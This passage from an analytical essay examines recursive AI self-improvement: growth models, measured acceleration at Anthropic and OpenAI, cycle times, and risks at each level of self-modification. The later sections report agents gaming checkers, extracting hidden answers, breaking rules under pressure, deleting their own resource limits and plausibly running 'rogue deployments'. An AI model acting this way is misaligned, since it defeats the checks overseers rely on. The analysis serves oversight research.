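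The studies also tested partly different models. The main InnovationEval comparison did not include Opus 5.5, and with multipliers doubling every three months, a slightly older model could be well behind it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Fable 5.1. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated its multiplier at about 1.7, though with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8, and it abandoned SDPO in Epoch AI's test despite apparently knowing that the method works.

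The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their tasks differ. TasteVal rewards combining and adapting known parts under a clear score, and its best runs did this. InnovationEval gives little credit for this because the existing method already contains most of what recombination would find. Neither study found any invention. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on their tasks may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

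### What this means for optimisers and loss functions

None of these studies gives separate results for the deepest levels. TasteVal's tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data. Kirgis and colleagues' two questions were about language models' personas and detecting changes in tables of data. InnovationEval comes closest, because SDPO is at or near level five: it changes how a model's mistakes become a training signal. But SDPO is only one method, and only two models attempted it without prior access to the answer.

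The earlier experiments on these levels fit the same pattern. Several searches produced loss functions and optimisers that worked, but their advantage disappeared in larger or fairer tests.

The programs at these levels are short, so testing one usually takes far longer than writing it. Writing code becomes important again when a new rule has to run efficiently on a large cluster. Muon is much slower in a basic implementation than in a carefully engineered one, so a laboratory whose agent could write only the basic version might reject a good optimiser for being slow. The 25% success rate on serving code, which also has to run fast, suggests that agents may still be weak at writing efficient code.

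Anthropic argues that a shortage of great ideas may not hold AI back much, because breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a good argument about the overall pace of progress, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found had already risen substantially. It is a weaker argument about reaching deeper levels of self-improvement, because a laboratory can make steady gains from better data, environments and settings without changing how its models learn. Agents that can't invent can still contribute at those levels, since recombining known parts has produced useful optimisers and losses, but they may not be able to find a fundamentally different learning rule.

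A version of TasteVal could settle the question more directly by pairing several Coders with several Researchers on tasks that allow changes only to the optimiser or the loss function, then testing the winners at a larger scale. If a better Coder improved the results more than a better Researcher did, code-writing would still be the tighter constraint at those levels.

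## Whether improvements compound

A swap test shows whether a system has become a better improver, but not whether improvements will come faster, because they may also be getting harder to find. An assessor can check which effect is stronger by timing successive equal gains, such as doublings of efficiency. If each gain takes less time than the last, the loop is speeding up. If the times stay the same, it is holding steady, and if they grow, it is slowing down.

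### The simplest growth model

Let *E* be efficiency, the amount of AI work a laboratory gets from each chip. The model is:

growth rate of *E* = *k* × *L*ᵖ / *E*ᵈ

*L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent *d* measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, traces equations of this kind to a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones.

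The returns to research effort are *r* = *p*/*d*. In the long run, each doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of efficiency.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling efficiency also doubles the research effort, so *L* grows in proportion to *E*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *E*^(*p* − *d*), and each doubling takes 2^(*d* − *p*) times as long as the last. When *d* = 1, this factor is 2^(1 − *r*).

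| *r* | Time compared with the last doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 |

At *r* = 0.7, efficiency never stops rising, but the eleventh doubling takes eight years. At *r* = 1.3, the thirtieth doubling takes less than a day, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings in the first 64 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The equation can still accurately describe part of the rise before some limit takes over.

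The model also leaves out improvements in the quality of automated researchers. Higher efficiency only increases their number, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that *r* is probably above 1. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone. The report estimates *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. For example, if software efficiency doubled every six months and the number of researchers doubled every nine months, *r* would be 1.5.

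Estimates of how fast software improves vary. The computing needed to train an image classifier to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that drop. Forethought settles on a halving time of six months for both training and running, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

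This is a reasonable reading of the history of language models, but it may not apply to a different kind of AI. Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the algorithm families saw almost no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades.

A more serious problem is that the researchers also had more chips every year over this period. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments those chips allowed, crediting it all to the researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high. An explosion on fixed hardware would not have those extra chips.

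Suppose we change the model so that research output depends on thinking to the power 0.6 and computing to the power 0.4. If computing stays fixed, the effective returns are 0.6 × *r*. An *r* of 1.3 then becomes 0.78, and successive doublings take 12, 14.0 and 16.3 months instead of speeding up. The 0.4 is invented, but at *r* = 1.3, any share for computing above 23% takes the effective returns below 1.

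Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so the effective supply of computing grows. This works only if experiments can stay the same size while the best models improve, and the evidence on that is mixed. AIRA-Compose's architectures were still ahead when scaled up from millions of parameters to a billion, but several optimisers lost most of their lead in larger tests. Better judgement can also make up for scarce chips. In TasteVal, the strongest model matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing.

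According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, most of the computing in AI research and development goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training runs. So if compute is a bottleneck, it is mainly because it limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. His Interconnects article *Lossy self-improvement*, written soon after Karpathy published autoresearch, describes three kinds of friction.

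- **Narrow targets.** Agents are good at lowering one loss or raising one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty of post-training in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which a laboratory has to gain without damaging other skills.
- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In the growth model, this duplication lowers *p*.
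- **Control of resources.** People decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, and they are unlikely to leave that entirely to AI. Lambert considers this a smaller friction, though a permanent one.

Lambert's claim that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at a single problem has held up least well. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly with as many as 10,000 agents working together (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Mathematics is unusually suited to this because a proof can be split into lemmas and each one checked. Training a general-purpose model has no equivalent check, so the friction may be stronger there.

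The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, still a sceptic about recursion, argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from building a process that sustains itself. He adds that an optimiser needs an objective, and nobody knows how to write one for a change of scientific paradigm. Lambert similarly worries that agents will excel at optimising for a given target but won't find the next paradigm. This is a better argument against an unlimited explosion than against a few years of rapid gains, which Lambert expects.

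Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. A forecast of linear progress is therefore hard to test until the forecaster names the measure.

### Data that efficiency can't supply

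Data, like computing, could hold research back if it doesn't become more plentiful as AI becomes more efficient. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that automated research depends on many skills learned through real experience, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done.

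Reed thinks, for example, that even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, an AI would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and people would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for leading laboratories, reports a similar shortage. Building environments that train models to resist malicious instructions requires expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre warned that rushing the work would "just produce slop". He has a commercial reason to stress how hard environments are to make, but his point agrees with the research on synthetic environments, where writing the code was easier than making the environments useful for training.

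Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, expects AI to get around the shortage by learning more from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than Waymo's cars needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. Davidson thinks automated researchers would probably find such a method quickly, and could develop it mostly on digital tasks, with a little real-world data to check that it generalises. Laboratories also have money to spend on the problem, and already pay billions of dollars a year for outside data.

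Humans learn from little data, so efficient learning is possible, but a search might not find a way to do it in months. A new method would probably require a deep change to the architecture, optimiser or loss function, and agents have not yet shown that they can invent such a change. Until they do, the supply of expert data will continue to limit progress on any skill that can't be checked automatically. It limits coding and mathematics less, because a program can verify the answers.

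The economists' models don't settle these disputes. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a paper with seven other economists, and their July 2026 METR note on it lists the ways an acceleration could stall. Data, training, experiments or the computing needed to run models could become scarce, or AI could get better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain quantity in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and they describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

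### Anthropic's measured speed

The best direct measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

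The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
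| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

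The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each laboratory had one such jump, with roughly steady progress before and after. Anthropic's jump could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

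Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It finds no acceleration on another measure, based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks like that.

METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the late-2025 jump, so the disagreement is mostly about what has sustained the pace since. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are roughly what an outsider would need to estimate *r*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,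 stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns prevented further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

Even if the main estimate is exactly right, it shows only one rise in pace. A laboratory that doubles its pace and then holds it steady has gained a great deal, but its improvements compound more strongly only if the pace keeps rising. An assessor would need to measure at least one more period in the same way to tell continuing acceleration from a single jump.

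### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has a longer record. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining but before any later training, such as reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it.

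The change is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. The test set is small, and it isn't clear whether the figures correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

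gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. On this account the steep fall is a catch-up, and it should level off once the backlog runs out. Several more models on the steep line would make that explanation much less plausible.

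Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's record with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A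 sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls therefore can't be treated as a sevenfold change in the rate of improvement, or combined with METR's estimate for Anthropic into a single value of *r*.

### How long each cycle takes

Ord argues that even much cleaner data of this kind could not settle the question, because whether growth runs away depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, which a few years of high returns don't determine. Returns above 1 over some period are only weak evidence of an explosion. Ord suggests also tracking the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes.

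The growth model ignores generation time because it treats feedback as continuous. In reality a laboratory has to finish an improved system before that system can help build the next one. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from those cycles add up without limit.

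If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 24 months, so the first condition is met. If the *n*th cycle instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total grows without limit, so the condition isn't met. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per cycle.

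In the example with *r* = 1.3, the eighth doubling should take 2.8 months. If each doubling requires a new model that takes at least three months to train, efficiency from then on doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. Progress no longer accelerates, but it is far faster than in the first year, when efficiency only doubled. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with growth speeding up while the cycles shorten, settling into a much faster exponential and eventually levelling off. Ord also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

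Generation time depends on what the system changes. In Ord's examples, a better scaffold takes seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

| Part that changes | When the improver benefits | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The next time it runs | Seconds or longer |
| Tasks and environments | After more training of the existing weights | Usually shorter than a pretraining run |
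| Loss function or optimiser for post-training | After another round of post-training on the same base model | Usually shorter than a pretraining run |
| Architecture, or the loss function or optimiser for pretraining | After a new model has trained | Months |

Deeper changes tend to take longer, but this doesn't match the five-part scale exactly. A new preference loss can improve an existing base model, whereas a new architecture usually requires training new weights.

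Short improvement cycles don't necessarily add up to large gains. Suppose the first edit to a harness makes an agent 5% better at improving itself, and each later edit brings half the gain of the one before. The total gain never exceeds about 10%, even after a thousand edits. If a new model instead brings a 30% gain every six months, the total reaches 2.9 times the starting level after two years. Ord expects gains from fast loops to level off like this if the model inside them stays fixed, because a harness is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Gains from new training tasks probably continue for longer, since training on them changes the weights, but eventually the network's capacity or the quality of the checks limits what it can learn from them.

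Each new model also gives the fast loops new room to improve, so the slow loop largely determines how quickly gains build up over several years. The fast loops can speed up the slow loop, for example if a better harness lets agents prepare the next training run sooner.

Forethought expects training runs to get shorter as algorithms improve, which would remove much of the delay. But if a new optimiser halves the computing a model needs, a laboratory can either finish in half the time or use the full time to train a stronger model. Two six-month cycles that each gain 30% multiply capability by 1.69 in a year. Four three-month cycles do better only if each gains more than about 14%, slightly less than half the gain of a six-month cycle.

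## How self-modification goes wrong at each level

Short cycles leave people less time to check one change before the next one builds on it. The checks they need depend on which part changed. The table includes the harness and the improver, which have no level on the scale but can do as much harm as anything on it.

| Part that changes | Typical harm | Sign | How easily people can inspect the change |
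|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The model learns habits that suit a faulty or unrealistic world | Scores rise in the simulator but not outside it | The code is readable, but most faults appear only when it runs |
| Task | The model learns to satisfy the checker without solving the problem | Odd solutions that pass; near-duplicate tasks; labels that disagree with independent answers | Each task is readable, but there may be a million |
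| Architecture | Safety training or monitoring works less well on the new network | The same safety training gives different results on the old and new networks | The edit is usually short, but its effect on behaviour is hard to predict |
| Optimiser | Training fails late in a run, or only at full scale | Sudden jumps in the loss; large differences between random seeds | Easy for a rule like Lion, very hard for a trained network like VeLO |
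| Loss function | The model learns a goal that the outer criterion doesn't measure | Gains vanish on a second test; behaviour differs where possible goals conflict | Easy to read for a formula like DiscoPOP's, very hard for a learned rule like DiscoRL's |
| Harness or improver | Later changes face weaker checks | Edits to tests, logs or limits; a better score that no edit explains | Each edit is readable, but there may be too many to review |

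Faulty checkers are common enough to matter at the task level. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models given only the task descriptions could trick the checker in 323 tasks, or 16%.

A checker like this does more damage in training than in testing. Suppose a model tries a trick in 2 of every 100 attempts at a hard task, and the trick always works. If 1% of the 98 honest attempts succeed, about two thirds of the rewards go to the trick, so training makes it more common. Zhong and colleagues address this by having one AI agent attack each checker and others help repair it before anyone trains on the task.

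Harm from a new architecture could be harder to notice. Suppose an agent finds a structure that lets a model do more reasoning in internal numbers and less in text. Every benchmark score might rise, and a search that keeps whatever lowers the loss would keep this change. But people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would have less to read.

### Reading the change

The depth of a change does not reliably predict how easily people can inspect it. DiscoPOP's formula is at the deepest level, yet it fits on one line. A set of a million training examples is at one of the shallowest levels, but someone reading one example a minute for eight hours each working day would need more than eight years to finish it.

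Sampling helps find common faults. Reading 3,000 random examples gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000, but for a fault that affects one in 100,000, the same chance requires reading about 300,000. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

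A learned rule, such as DiscoRL's, has no lines of code or examples to read, and experiments on its inputs and memory can't show what it will do in a new situation. Assessors of both learned rules and large datasets have to rely mostly on testing the resulting models.

### Cheating in the Meta-Agent Challenge

A change to the improver is usually ordinary code, so reading it is easier than knowing whether to trust the score used to justify it. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to write a second agent, which then worked on mathematics, science, programming or terminal tasks using a weaker model. The coding agents could test their work on practice problems as often as time allowed, but the final test problems stayed hidden. The agents they wrote beat the average of the human-designed agents in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and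 subject.

Each combination had three runs, and an auditing agent read the code and logs of all 117. It flagged five runs for cheating. None of the five gained a higher test score, because the test answers were in a separate container that the agents couldn't reach. While the benchmark was still in development, GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the answers to all 591 science practice questions through a debugging channel, but those answers didn't help on the test either.

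Bhavsar writes in an overview of the field that the papers on this kind of cheating agree that it becomes more frequent and more subtle as models get stronger. But Lu and colleagues report no such trend, and five cases are too few to establish one. At least three of the five came from GPT-5.3-Codex, whose agents averaged below the human-designed ones in all five subjects. A trend could still exist if stronger models cheat in ways the auditor misses.

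There is better evidence that pressure leads agents to break rules. When the researchers told agents to attack the evaluation, the agents almost always refused. The researchers then gave agents the normal task but withheld the key to the model they needed, which made honest work nearly impossible. The agents broke the rules in seven of eight trials. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight, though that is a small sample.

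In mathematics, GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged run scored 1.7%, while its other two scored 25% and 38%, so checking for unusually high scores would not have revealed the cheating. The auditor found it by reading what the agent did, much as researchers caught the Darwin Gödel Machine removing the markers its score depended on.

### The argument that data is riskier

If people can't inspect every change equally well, they need to decide where to look hardest. Quintin Pope, who wrote the forum post on supervising AIs that improve AIs, tentatively argues for changes to training data over changes to training algorithms. Pope gives three reasons:

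1. A model gets most of its behaviour from its data. One architecture may learn from context better than another, but it is unlikely to be more hostile or biased, so Pope calls most algorithmic changes "value neutral".
2. Language models were already good at simple data work and far from human level at AI research, so AI-driven changes to data were the more immediate concern.
3. Existing safety methods should survive a new algorithm. A language model that used another operation in place of attention would probably still respond to training on human feedback, perhaps after some annoying tuning.

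The second reason is out of date. Pope wrote when GPT-4 was new, and agents now routinely edit architectures, optimisers and losses. The other two reasons don't depend on how capable the models are.

Pope's main example of harm is a model that filters its own training data. Suppose it is slightly prejudiced against some group and removes texts it finds implausible. It will remove too many favourable texts about the group, and the next model, trained on what remains, will be more prejudiced and filter more heavily. Any mild preference can grow in the same way, including one for a particular style of writing. An outsider could also exploit the process by getting a chatbot to express an opinion and then rating the answer highly, hoping that the developer trains on it.

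### The argument that objectives and improvers matter more

A bad dataset affects the models that train on it. A bad objective affects what every later model learns from any dataset, and a bad improver keeps producing bad changes until someone replaces it. Liu and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen target or unreliable feedback can make errors accumulate across iterations. On this view, a developer should worry most about the few changes that influence all the others.

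The experiments give some support to both arguments. The work on automated architecture design doesn't contradict Pope's claim that new structures are value neutral, but autoresearch and AIRA-Compose could hardly have done so, because they measured loss or accuracy, not values. Pope also wanted experiments on whether new algorithms interfere with safety methods, which suggests the third reason was partly a guess.

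The claim is much weaker for loss functions, which Pope counts as part of the training algorithm along with architectures. DiscoPOP's negative film reviews, for instance, were probably due to the shape of the loss. One of Pope's own examples is also evidence against the claim. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model's final answers more accurate but introduced more mistakes into its written reasoning. Pope uses this to show how a model's words can drift from their meaning, and a reward for correct answers caused that drift.

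There is also direct evidence of harm from improvers. STOP's improver deleted its own resource limits. In the Red Queen experiments, the reviewer favored AI-written papers and would have passed that bias on to every writer the search selected.

However, both teams fixed the problem, which is the best reply for Pope's side. Undoing the effects of a bad dataset can be harder, because the developer has to find the dataset, retrain the model, and then look for any of the model's outputs that have since entered other datasets.

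The two arguments are more similar than they appear, because the model in Pope's example is an improver that selects its successor's training data. The harm grows because each successor then does the same for the next model. If people had filtered the data once with the same prejudice, the bias would not have grown. Whether a change helps choose later changes therefore seems a better guide to risk than whether it alters data or an algorithm.

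### Drift across generations

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of favourable and hostile texts about a group, and a filter removes 10% of the favourable texts and none of the hostile ones.

| Passes through the filter | Share of hostile texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 62.9% |
| 10 | 74.1% |

This assumes that the filter never gets worse. In Pope's example it would, so the share would rise faster.

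The table also shows how a reasonable check can fail. No single pass moves the share by more than 2.7 percentage points, so an assessor who compares each model with the previous one and accepts any difference below 3 points will approve all ten generations. If the assessor instead compared each model with a fixed early version, the difference would exceed 3 points at the second pass, when the share reaches 55.2%.

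Such a comparison works only for traits that someone thought to measure. Pope proposes a way to find the others:

1. Sample many conversations from the old model and the new one.
2. Group all the texts by what they are about, and have another model label each group.
3. Look for groups that come mostly from one of the two models.

If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new model, training has probably made it write more positively about geese, whether or not anyone intended this. The method can't find a change that shows only in situations missing from the sample. For instance, the two policies for the maze with green exits would look the same until someone included a green dead end.

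Pope also distinguishes first-order values, which concern satisfying people in one interaction, from second-order values, which concern staying in line with people's preferences over many rounds of learning. Most safety training and tests cover only first-order values. A model could pass all these tests and still make choices that nobody had tested if asked to prepare its successor's training data.

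### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Developers have mostly turned these worries into thresholds on speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

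Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July (Anthropic, 2026, policy page), so a claim about "the threshold" needs a date. Version 3.1, from April, clarified the threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or expects it.

It was hard to tell when Anthropic crossed this threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

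METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further when METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace in November. Cotra wrote, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

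On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Including expected progress is sensible. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is too uncertain to show whether it is above or below two, so a rule that required proof might not take effect for a long time. The drawback is that expected progress is the company's own forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check.

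Better measurement may not come soon. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Surveying staff has problems too. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. The report's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

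### What METR was allowed to see and publish

The value of an outside check depends on the assessor's access and on who controls the text. Three METR assessments of Anthropic from autumn 2026 had quite different terms. The first was a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarizes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the second. The third is the study of Anthropic's pace.

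| Assessment | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment in the August risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Pace of AI research, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

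Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR took no payment for the study of Anthropic's pace, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

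These terms are clearly better than the right to veto, because a company can no longer bury a result it dislikes. But they require readers to trust METR instead of the company, since METR saw evidence that nobody else can check. Even publishing everything might not settle the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

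### What a speed threshold misses

A threshold on the rate of progress applies to the combined effect of every level. A better harness, a new set of training environments and a faster optimiser all raise the rate, and a developer can't tell from the rate alone which of them raised it. Combining the effects is useful for judging whether improvements compound, because the developer doesn't have to guess in advance where the gains will come from.

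It is a weakness for nearly all the harms in the first table, because they can occur at any speed. A new loss function might change a model's goals without changing its benchmark scores. If an improver weakened its own tests and those tests fed into the measure, the result could even look like faster progress. The estimate of Anthropic's pace also covers only well-specified tasks, where a bad change is easiest to catch.

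Some outside researchers do study behaviour directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to that finding.

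There is no agreed list of signals for the deeper levels. The Institute for Security and Technology says on its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page that people broadly agree about the risk but not about what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. A developer could begin by recording, for each change, which part it altered, what proposed it and whether it will help to choose later changes. Such a record would be useful because a laboratory could stay at 1.3 times its old pace for years, never coming near the threshold, while each model filters the data for the next.
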